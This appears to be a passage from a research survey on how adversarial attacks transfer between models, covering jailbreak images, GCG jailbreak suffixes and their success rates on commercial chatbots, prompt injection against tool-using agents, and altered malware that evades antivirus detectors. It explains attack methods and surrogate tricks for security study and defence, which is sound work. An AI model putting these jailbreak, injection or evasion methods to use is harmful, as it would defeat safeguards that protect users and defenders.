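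Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, had found the same imbalance with a single attack, PGD. They compared ViT, two convolutional networks and three hybrids that combine features of both. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they used only images that all six models classified correctly, which left 19,367 from three collections of small images. They limited the change to 4/255 because at 8/255 many of the transfer rates reached 100%, which made it impossible to distinguish the models.

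Each model received one score for how well its adversarial examples fooled the other five, and another for how easily the others' examples fooled it. These scores combine several success rates and are not percentages of images. On CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, the transformer ViT scored 0.88 as a source and 0.30 as a target. The convolutional networks averaged 0.59 as sources and 0.96 as targets, and the hybrids fell in between on both. ViT was therefore the best choice both for generating attacks and for resisting them.

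Li and colleagues concluded that transfer depends heavily on architecture and little on the dataset. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker, partly because the pattern was much fainter on STL-10, one of the three datasets. The experiment's design also favours the second claim. All six models had first learned from the same large image collection, and the researchers retrained only the final classifying layer for each new dataset, so changing the dataset could make little difference.

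The paper's title refers to security, and its introduction discusses malware and network intrusion detection, but all its experiments use pictures of everyday things. Li and colleagues argue that transformers for malware share building blocks with those for images, but they leave the question of whether the results carry over for future work.

### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

An attacker may want to jailbreak a model that reads both images and text, rather than make it give a wrong label. In two 2024 studies, researchers tried to make jailbreak images transfer between such models and failed. Gupta and colleagues tried to explain those results.

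The larger experiment is in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 40 open models, including 18 built for the purpose. An attack counted as successful if it produced answers that another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, rated as both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions. An image always worked on the model used to make it, and did so for many different requests. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) or the same language model.

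Ensembles, which had helped against classifiers, did not help here. Schaeffer and colleagues made images against three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one. They suggest that an image has so many adjustable pixels that the search can succeed against eight models by exploiting the quirks of each, without finding anything they have in common.

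They then tested cases where transfer should be easy. Three models that had the same starting point as the source but were trained on additional data gave harmful and useful answers 40% to 60% of the time, compared with about 15% before the attack and 87.5% on the source. Training the source further also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the rate was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack. An image made against eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack. However, no image transferred to one target whose connection between image encoder and language model had gone through a separate first stage of training, which suggests that this connection strongly affects transfer.

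The second study, *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024), tested Chameleon, a family of models from Meta that converts images and text into one shared set of tokens. The best image made against the version with 7 billion parameters produced unsafe answers to 72.5% of 80 harmful requests not used to make it, compared with 2.5% without an attack. On the version with 30 billion parameters, the success rate was 0%. On LLaVA-1.6, an unrelated model, it was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request in 80.

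To make the attack possible, Rando and colleagues replaced Chameleon's conversion of images into tokens with an approximation, and they measured their best results with the approximation in place. They built two versions of the attack. When they restored the normal conversion, the success rate of images made for individual requests fell from 70.0% to zero for one version and from 71.3% to 47.5% for the other. The first version's failure on other models is therefore weak evidence about transfer, since its images no longer worked on Chameleon itself. The second version's failure is better evidence, because its images still worked on the unmodified Chameleon about half the time but did no better on the other two models.

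Rando and colleagues also tried text attacks made on the same source, and one reached 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6, so the target was vulnerable to some transferred attacks.

A 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues reported that jailbreak images do transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this because the paper counted any answer that did not begin with a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer's team gave the target model one of the paper's example requests without an image, the answer was almost identical to the one given with the image.

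Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether transferable jailbreak images are possible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say a different way of optimising the images might have changed the result.

### Images that commercial models misdescribe

By 2026, researchers were reporting high transfer rates to closed commercial models, but for a different goal. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered the first image in each of 1,000 pairs so that a model would describe it as if it were the second. To a person, the altered image still looked like the original. They made the changes using openly available image encoders, without access to the commercial models' internals.

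For each attempt, the target model described the altered image and the image it was meant to imitate, in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows the results from August 2026 as shares of the 1,000 pairs.

| Target model | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
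| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

There is good evidence that a lenient judge did not inflate these figures. In a test on six slightly older commercial models, the weakest attack succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs on average, so GPT-4o rarely matched descriptions of unrelated pictures. A success means only that the two descriptions appeared to share a main subject, and they may have differed in detail.

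A more serious concern is that Jia and colleagues tuned the attack's settings on those six older models, using 100 pairs for each. With the chosen settings, the success rate averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs but 75.0% on the full 1,000. An attacker with no feedback from the target could not tune in this way. The five models in the table are a fairer test because the paper describes no tuning on them, and the success rate on those models averaged 66.7%.

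Simple image processing offers limited protection. On 100 pairs for each of the six older models, JPEG compression lowered the attacks' average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of six defences, a network trained to remove adversarial changes, lowered it to 58.7%.

Other work from 2026 shows that attacks do not always transfer at high rates. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, still describe limited transfer to unseen models as a common weakness of attacks on models trained with images and text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, looked for a cause by comparing which parts of a picture matter most to different models. They marked the most important fifth of the picture for LLaVA and for each of two CLIP encoders, which are common source models for such attacks.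 The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was about 0.11, roughly what would be expected if each fifth were chosen at random. An attack that concentrates on what matters to the encoder can therefore miss what the full model uses. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report better transfer, including to commercial models, when the attack concentrates on the regions that correspond to a written description of the image.

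### Why one goal transfers and the other does not

The results from 2024 and 2026 look contradictory, but the experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Rando and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Break a refusal | Break a refusal | Cause a chosen wrong description |
| Source | One or more complete vision-language models | One complete model, Chameleon 7B | Several image encoders |
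| Permitted change | Any image | Any image | At most 16/255 per pixel |
| Success | Answer rated harmful and useful | Answer judged unsafe | Descriptions rated similar |
| Result on unseen models | Little or none, except on close relatives | 0% and 10.0% (8.8% without an attack) | 55.7% to 81.2% |

The size of the allowed change does not easily explain why only some images transferred. The jailbreak images could take any form, even meaningless noise, and still failed to transfer, while the images that did transfer had to stay close to an original. A tight limit might even help transfer, if Schaeffer's team is right that too much freedom makes the search more likely to exploit quirks.

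The success criterion also explains little. Requiring an unsafe answer is stricter than requiring a similar description, but the jailbreaks would have failed under a looser standard too. Chameleon 30B refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack, and exactly the same share with each of the universal jailbreak images.

The remaining differences are the goal and the source models. An attack on the description only has to change what the image appears to show. Encoders trained on similar pictures are likely to represent a dog or a car in related ways, so a change that makes several of them represent an image as a dog has a fair chance of working on another. The language model then describes what it receives, as usual. A jailbreak image has to do more, because it must push the language model into behaviour that its training discourages. It does so through an internal connection that differs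 from one model to the next. Gupta and colleagues also locate the problem there in their account of input space and representation space.

Both kinds of experiment tested versions of LLaVA-1.6. The description attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded on 88.5% of pairs, while the jailbreak images of Rando and colleagues succeeded on one additional request out of 80. The two teams used different versions of the model, and LLaVA's encoder comes from the CLIP family, so it may closely resemble the encoders used to make the description attack. Even so, the contrast suggests that the target model does not explain the difference in results.

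The attack's goal is probably not the whole explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues list two earlier papers whose attacks sought a particular output rather than a jailbreak, and those attacks did not transfer either. Separating the effect of the goal from that of the source models would require testing both goals with the same source models, target models and limit on changes to the image, which none of these studies did.

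## Experiments with language models

Rando and colleagues found that a text attack could transfer to a model on which their jailbreak images had failed. Such text attacks are derived from gradient attacks on images, but researchers had to redesign the method before it worked on words.

### From pixels to words

FGSM and PGD rely on being able to make a pixel slightly brighter or darker. A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change a token slightly and can only replace it with another. Soft prompts avoid this problem by replacing the tokens with vectors that can be adjusted freely, but these vectors usually don't match any real tokens, so nobody can type them into a chatbot.

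Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, trace one solution to HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers. HotFlip writes the token at each position as a list e with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a single 1. It then computes the gradient as if those entries could vary smoothly, which gives an estimate of how a swap would change the loss:

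L(after) ≈ L(before) + (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Demontis and colleagues used the same approximation for small changes to an input. But replacing a whole token is a large change, so the approximation can be badly wrong. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, therefore used the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then ran the model to see which ones helped.

Attacks on text classifiers also needed a different limit on changes to the input. An image attacker keeps the size of the change, ε, small so that people don't notice it, but a reader can always see that a word has changed. Attacks on text classifiers therefore have to preserve the meaning, for example by replacing words only with synonyms, because changing a film review from praise to complaint also changes its correct label. Jailbreaks don't need this limit because, as Zou and colleagues point out, a model should refuse a harmful request however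 it is worded. The attacker may therefore add any text, including gibberish.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. It uses gradients to shortlist token swaps that should make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It then tests a sample of these swaps on the model and keeps the best. GCG is the main example of method transfer from image models to language models, and researchers have since adapted it to work on the bytes of program files.

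GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering swaps at every position at once, which made it much more effective. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a GCG suffix made with 25 harmful requests worked on 84% of 100 others, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

### The 2023 transfer rates

Zou and colleagues developed suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, then tested them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table shows the share of those requests that each model complied with.

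| Target model | No attack | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column became the best-known result, but it is for an attacker who gets up to four tries per request. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer complied.

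GPT-3.5 may have been unusually easy to attack because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, making it a partial copy of GPT-3.5 and so a good surrogate. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by making similar copies of other commercial models. They also suspected that a filter in Claude 2's chat interface had blocked some of their prompts. Transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the suffix's fit to its source models kept improving slightly. Demontis and colleagues' theory predicts this overfitting when a search exploits peculiarities of the surrogate.

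The test used to judge answers probably inflated these rates. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which adopted the same test, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Schaeffer and colleagues later criticised a similar test in work on jailbreak images. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that a phrase check of this kind gave much higher success rates than grading by GPT-4o on every model tested.

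### Suffixes that were not universal

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models. (An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.) They used 25 harmful requests and classified the answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. For each model, they calculated the change in the share of requests it answered harmfully when a suffix was added.

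Six of the models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco, using the same combinations of source models as in 2023, barely raised the harmful share on these six on average. They worked better on some models that had only learned to imitate example answers, such as Koala-7B, but had little effect on a few others of this kind. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, produced the same pattern.

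These results are consistent with the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the original phrase check and got similar rates on the open models both teams tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that the 2023 claim looked general because the earlier team had tried few open models with this kind of safety training.

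Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because suffixes made directly on the larger version raised its share of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average, so they had little effect to transfer.

Preference optimisation does not fully explain the resistance. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way, and it was as easy to attack as one trained on examples alone. They also trained a model to imitate Llama 2's answers. It learned to refuse harmful requests but did not acquire Llama 2's resistance to suffixes. A model's refusals in ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands an attack.

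*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a GCG suffix made on one model with one request can work on many requests and on other models. Meade and colleagues conclude only that GCG does not reliably produce transferable suffixes, so both findings can be true. Unreliable transfer is a bigger obstacle for an attacker with a single attempt than for one who can test many suffixes on the target and needs only one to work.

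### Newer targets

Transfer rates are much lower on most newer commercial models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG succeeded on a single try 98.3% of the time against GPT-3.5, 12.7% against GPT-4o and 1.3% against Claude Sonnet 4. An attack that the paper labels "Adaptive" did better against Claude Sonnet 4, succeeding 11.9% of the time on a single try and on 44% of requests when the attacker could try repeatedly.

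Transfer rates from different studies do not form a reliable trend, even for models with the same name. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG attacks developed on Llama 2 succeeded only 9% of the time on that model and 15.5% of the time when transferred to GPT-3.5. The choice of source model can therefore matter as much as the age of the target, and the judge may also account for some of the difference in rates.

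Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, such as an email, to divert it from its task. The researchers tested agents, which are models that can use tools, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email. Software checked this by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards, which avoided the problem of judging answers.

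Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to this setting and tested it on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Injections made on that model worked about 25% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. TAP, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the injection using the target's responses, succeeded about 5% of the time on GPT-5, so access to the target gave the attacker an advantage that a small surrogate did not.

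Even these figures are becoming outdated. Hofer and colleagues published their GPT-5 results in June 2026, and by August Jia and colleagues were attacking GPT-5.6 with images. Companies can also change a model or its filters without announcing it, which is why Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models. Open models stay fixed, so others can repeat an experiment, but most are much smaller than the systems an outside attacker would want to target.

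### Similar models share weaknesses

Two studies from 2025 look for the causes of transfer in the models' internal representations. The first, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025; also circulated as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak strategies, including human-written ones such as role-play, to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered all 10,329 resulting prompts ten times, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

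The study uses two predictors. The first is the strength of a jailbreak, which is its average score over the source model's ten answers. The second is the similarity of the two models, which is how much they agree on which harmless prompts are close to each other. For each of 10,000 such prompts, Angell and colleagues found the 100 others with the closest representations in each model. They then divided the number of neighbour pairs found in both models by the number found in at least one. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, for example, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

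No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Transfer here is the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that a jailbreak's strength on the source doesn't help predict whether it works on the target. Because this is not a success rate, it can be high for two models even if very few jailbreaks work on either.

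So far this is only a correlation. Angell and colleagues then tried to increase similarity by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. They did this for three pairs of models from different families, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training, but none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. With Gemma 2 as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from agreeing on about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59.

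In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then transferred better to the teacher. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and GCG attacks made on the student. The experiment is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed, and its result supports their explanation for GPT-3.5's vulnerability. It also means an attacker might improve a surrogate for a commercial model by asking that model only innocent questions, although the teachers in this experiment were open models.

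The intervention shows that distillation increases transfer. Distillation also changes much else about the student, so the result does not prove that the change in similarity is the reason. Similarity and transfer also followed different patterns during training, with similarity jumping early and then levelling off. Angell and colleagues suggest that the patterns differed because they measured similarity at only one layer.

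A later paper, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), measured similarity with CKA and transfer with GCG attacks. Within families of models, more similar pairs shared more attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, more similar pairs shared slightly fewer attacks, with a correlation of −0.34. Angell and colleagues combined pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, so common ancestry may explain part of the trend they found. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the representations of Llama 2 7B Chat predicted with about 75% accuracy or more whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version of that model.

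Wertheizer and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention, training five models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of 1,900 attacks developed on other models fell from 36% to 1.1%. The full method also trains the model to refuse, so the drop does not isolate the effect of similarity. Training only for different representations also stopped nearly all attacks, but at the strength used it garbled answers to harmless requests. Even with the full method, attacks that directly altered the token vectors of the two largest defended models succeeded 40% to 88% of the time.

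### How a suffix weakens refusal

The second study of causes examines the suffix rather than the pair of models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tested whether a suffix made for one request also worked on the other 99.

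Their main predictors depend on the refusal direction, a direction in a model's representations that other researchers had found to control refusal. It is the average representation of harmful requests minus the average representation of harmless ones:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If a is the representation of a request and a′ is its representation with the suffix added, the suffix push is

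push = a · v − a′ · v

A large push means the suffix moved the request away from refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured how closely the request aligned with v before the attack, how far the suffix moved it at right angles to v, and how similar in meaning the two requests were.

Push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other measures held at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Requests more closely aligned with refusal were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Movement at right angles to v had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity of meaning, analysed separately, explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model.

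Some of the link between push and success is expected, because a suffix that weakens the internal signal for refusal should make refusal less likely. There is also much less evidence about transfer between models than the number of suffixes suggests, because most of these tests were within one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2, and push again predicted which of the Llama 3.2 suffixes succeeded. Too few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama 3.2 to find any significant predictor.

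Ball and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the predictors could be used. In the first, they reworded the requests and measured how changes in alignment with refusal correlated with changes in the success rate. The correlations had the expected sign but were weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. In the second, they altered GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix. Favouring movement at right angles raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 combinations. These are the best results from six settings each, and some other settings did worse than ordinary GCG. Neither intervention tested transfer to a different model.

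The judging was more reliable than in much earlier work. A human checked 2,000 answers and agreed with the AI judge on 98.65% of them.

### Using transfer for defence

If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a small one, a defender can try each prompt on the small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built such a safeguard in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A tiny "draft" model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 2 checks them. If more than 15% look unsafe, the system refuses the request without sending it to the large model.

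This can work even if some attacks fail to transfer, since a few unsafe drafts are enough. Transfer from large models to small ones varied widely. GCG attacks reached a transfer rate of 88% for some pairs of models, while most AutoDAN attacks, which use a kind of simulated evolution to write more fluent prompts, stayed below 20%.

The safeguard's benefits varied in the same way. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, the better version of the safeguard reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, or 32.4% overall. The prompt-only guard already caught 71.6% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3 70B. Compared with a guard that reads the large model's finished answer, the safeguard reduced the rate by an average of 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%. This advantage was consistent only for Llama 3. The clearest gain was in speed, as the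 safeguard caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a complete answer took more than 334 seconds in the slowest case.

Cai and colleagues report that the safeguard wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, about the same as the other two guards. That figure may be too low. In a separate analysis in the paper, accuracy on harmless prompts reached 95%, a false-alarm rate of 5%, when the threshold was 20% of drafts, and a threshold of 15% should cause more false alarms. The harmless prompts were also general writing and reasoning tasks, which are less likely to cause false alarms than legitimate questions about medicines or computer security.

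It is also unclear how much of the detection depends on transfer. One of the two draft models, OPT-125M, only predicts text and has no safety training, so it may write something unsafe in response to a harmful request even if the attack has no effect on it. Testing the same requests without the attack would help show how much the attack contributes.

The large models in the tests were Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3, all from 2024. More seriously, Cai and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the safeguard and looks for a prompt that breaks the large model but produces only safe drafts. They argue that such a prompt would be hard to find with gradients because the two models divide text into different tokens. That difference would not hinder an attack like TAP, which only rewrites text and reads the responses.

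## Experiments with malware and network intrusion detectors

Changing malware or network traffic to evade a detector can break the attack, whereas a jailbreak suffix can work even if it is gibberish. Malware may crash if a few bytes are changed in the wrong place, and a flood of traffic slowed enough to look like ordinary browsing no longer overwhelms its victim. Yet many experiments never check that the attack still works after the changes.

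### Feature space and problem space

Many malware detectors examine a file without running it. They first reduce the file to a list of numbers, such as its size, how many functions it imports from other software and how often each byte value occurs. Network intrusion detectors often do the same with a flow record, which summarises one connection by its duration and the packets and bytes sent each way. These lists make up feature space, and the files and connections themselves make up problem space.

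Let φ stand for the program that computes the features, so that a file z has the features x = φ(z). An attack such as FGSM or PGD works on x and returns an altered list, x + δ. To use the result, the attacker needs a working file z′ for which

φ(z′) = x + δ

Finding that file is the inverse mapping problem. φ has no inverse, because it discards most of the file and many different files share the same features. It also has no gradient that the attacker could use to choose which bytes to change. Many values of x + δ match no possible file. For example, a program cannot import 12.3 functions, and a connection cannot use a protocol halfway between two real ones.

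Attackers usually work in the other direction. They start from a modification T that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, apply it to the file and recompute the features:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here δ is the change they wanted and η is whatever else the modification altered along the way.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi and colleagues, 2020) formally sets out four conditions for a realistic attack, which *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) restates. The attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any cleaning the defender does before classifying the file.

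An attacker can usually add features to an Android app safely by adding code, but removing a feature may take out something the malware needs. Demontis and colleagues therefore allowed their attack only to add features.

In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) trains detectors on artificial feature lists that match no real file, to prepare them for new variants of rare malware. Such lists don't help an attacker, because a detector receives only real files once in use.

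### Transfer between Windows malware detectors

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, attacked detectors with altered Windows programs instead of altered numerical inputs. Their system chose modifications from a set meant to preserve the program's behaviour, submitted the altered file to the detector and learned from the verdict which modifications tended to work. After each success, it removed every unnecessary change. It needed no gradient and saw only whether the detector flagged the file.

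The experiments used two research detectors that work quite differently. EMBER computes about 2,350 features and classifies them with decision trees, while MalConv is a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes. After the attack, EMBER missed 74.4% of the malicious files it had originally detected, and MalConv missed 97.7%. The equivalent rates for three commercial antivirus products ranged from about 32% to 48%. The tests covered only the part of each product that examines files without running them.

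Song and colleagues then tested each detector against the files that had evaded the others. More than 80% transferred between the two research detectors, despite their different designs and inputs. Fewer than 7% transferred between the research detectors and the commercial products. Two of the commercial products shared more evasions with each other than with the rest, and Song and colleagues inferred that both used some machine learning.

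The changes that remained in the successful files suggest why. EMBER and MalConv mostly failed when the overall mix of bytes in a file changed. The commercial products were often sensitive to tiny structural details, and a one-byte change got 33 files past one of them. Such a change breaks a match with a known piece of malware but hardly affects a statistical model. Removing unnecessary changes probably lowered the transfer rates too, since a change that had no effect on the first detector might have helped against the second.

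Modifications designed to preserve a program's behaviour can still change it. Song and colleagues ran altered files in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing malware, and compared their behaviour with the originals. After a single modification, 217 of 225 files (96%) still behaved the same way. With modifications from an earlier system, Gym-Malware, only 93 of 253 (37%) did. If researchers don't run the altered files, their evasion rate could therefore include many that no longer work.

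Malware that evades a file scanner can still be blocked when it runs. Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware samples and ran them on machines protected by the commercial products. Two products blocked the samples when they ran. On the machine with the third, all 30 encrypted the files, although that product's online version detected all 30 samples.

### Commercial antivirus in 2026

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) repeated the comparison with commercial products on a larger scale. They ran five attack systems in six configurations on two collections of Windows malware, one labelled by family and the other by type, such as spyware. For each original file they kept at most one altered version, normally the one that EMBER scored as least suspicious. This gave them 77,943 altered files.

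EMBER missed altered versions of 98.4% of the files it had originally detected in the family collection and 92.2% of those in the type collection. But this version of EMBER, trained on files from 2018, was easy to evade. It detected only 42.1% of the unaltered files in the family collection. EMBER2024, a newer detector, caught 97.6% of the same files, and the attack systems rarely evaded it.

Košťál and Jureček submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which at the time scanned each file with 70 antivirus engines. Attacks tuned to EMBER transferred poorly to these engines, and worst to ten leading products. Attacks tuned to other detectors generally did better. Some lesser-known engines missed many altered files from most of the attack systems, so commercial antivirus products differ greatly in strength.

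The final collection understates what some attacks could do, because selecting the file with the best EMBER score favours changes that work on EMBER. However, Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still ran, and a broken file is no threat even if it evades an antivirus product. The engines on VirusTotal may also use different settings from the products that customers install, such as having cloud analysis turned off.

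Earlier results cited by Košťál and Jureček show that tuning an attack to one detector can work against transfer. An attack system called AMG learned to evade EMBER 53.8% of the time, but the same learned attack evaded commercial engines only 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 11.7% when AMG chose its modifications at random. Gym-Malware showed the same pattern. On one set of files, its learned attack lowered the median number of engines that detected a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, while random modifications lowered it to 16. In both cases the attack had learned the weaknesses of one detector, much as a long gradient search can overfit to its source model.

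Commercial products are vulnerable to an attacker who can test against them. MalwareTotal, a newer system, had reported evasion rates of 92.6% and 98.5% against two commercial products.

Altered files can also do harm if they get into training data. Security companies often label new files with the help of existing detectors, so a file that fools the labelling detector may enter the next training set marked as harmless. Košťál and Jureček simulated this with a new detector that originally missed 26.1% of the altered files in the family collection. When altered files with the wrong label made up 0.5% of its training data, it missed 92.8%. Its score on ordinary files barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. If at most a tenth of the added files had the wrong label, the detector usually became better at catching altered malware. Whether new training data strengthens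 or weakens a detector can therefore depend on what share of the evasions transfer to the labelling detector.

This detector caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection, which suggests it had learned rather narrow patterns. A detector trained on that more varied collection did much worse at the start, missing 72.9% of altered files, but tolerated slightly more mislabelling before its performance fell.

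### Reusing a strategy

An attacker can also reuse a trained attack strategy without reusing the files it produced. McFadden and colleagues trained a strategy on a surrogate to choose which fragments of harmless code to add to Android malware and when to submit the result. They then compared two ways of attacking a target. In the first, called input transfer, they sent the target the finished apps that had fooled the surrogate. In the second, they ran the trained strategy against the target itself, with up to 20 submissions per app and only a verdict of "harmless" or "malicious" in return.

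McFadden and colleagues used seven types of detector, three sets of features and two training periods, and tested all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. The table gives the share of malicious apps that evaded the target. The rates cover only malware that every detector had caught before the attack, so a detector's ordinary mistakes do not inflate them.

| How the surrogate and target differ | Reused apps | Reused strategy |
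|---|---|---|
| Training samples only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of detector | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Set of features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Type, features and training period | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| All pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% |

Four in ten altered apps failed to transfer even between detectors of the same type with the same features. The transfer rate fell to 44.7% when the detector type differed, but further differences hardly changed the average. Some detectors were harder to evade than average. When everything differed, only 4.2% of reused apps evaded DRMD, a detector that learns by trial and error.

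The comparison favours the strategy, because it gets 20 tries while a finished app gets one. McFadden and colleagues also tested an attack that chose its modifications and submissions at random, and it succeeded 59.4% of the time within 20 tries. So about 16 of the 35 percentage points separating the reused strategy from the reused apps come from repeated attempts with feedback, and the other 19 come from what the strategy learned on the surrogate. On average, the strategy overtook the reused apps within three submissions.

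These results fall between feature space and problem space. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each code fragment would change the features, then ran the attacks on the resulting feature values. Every change therefore corresponds to an edit someone could make to a real app. But the rates hold only if each app would run correctly with all its added fragments.

### One step against ten

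In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied the image attacks to malware features almost unchanged. They took files from EMBER2018, a collection of features from Windows programs, and described each with only 30 summary numbers. Their target was a random forest of 200 decision trees. They trained a small neural network to reproduce the forest's predictions, attacked the network with FGSM and a ten-step version of PGD, and then tested the altered numbers on the forest.

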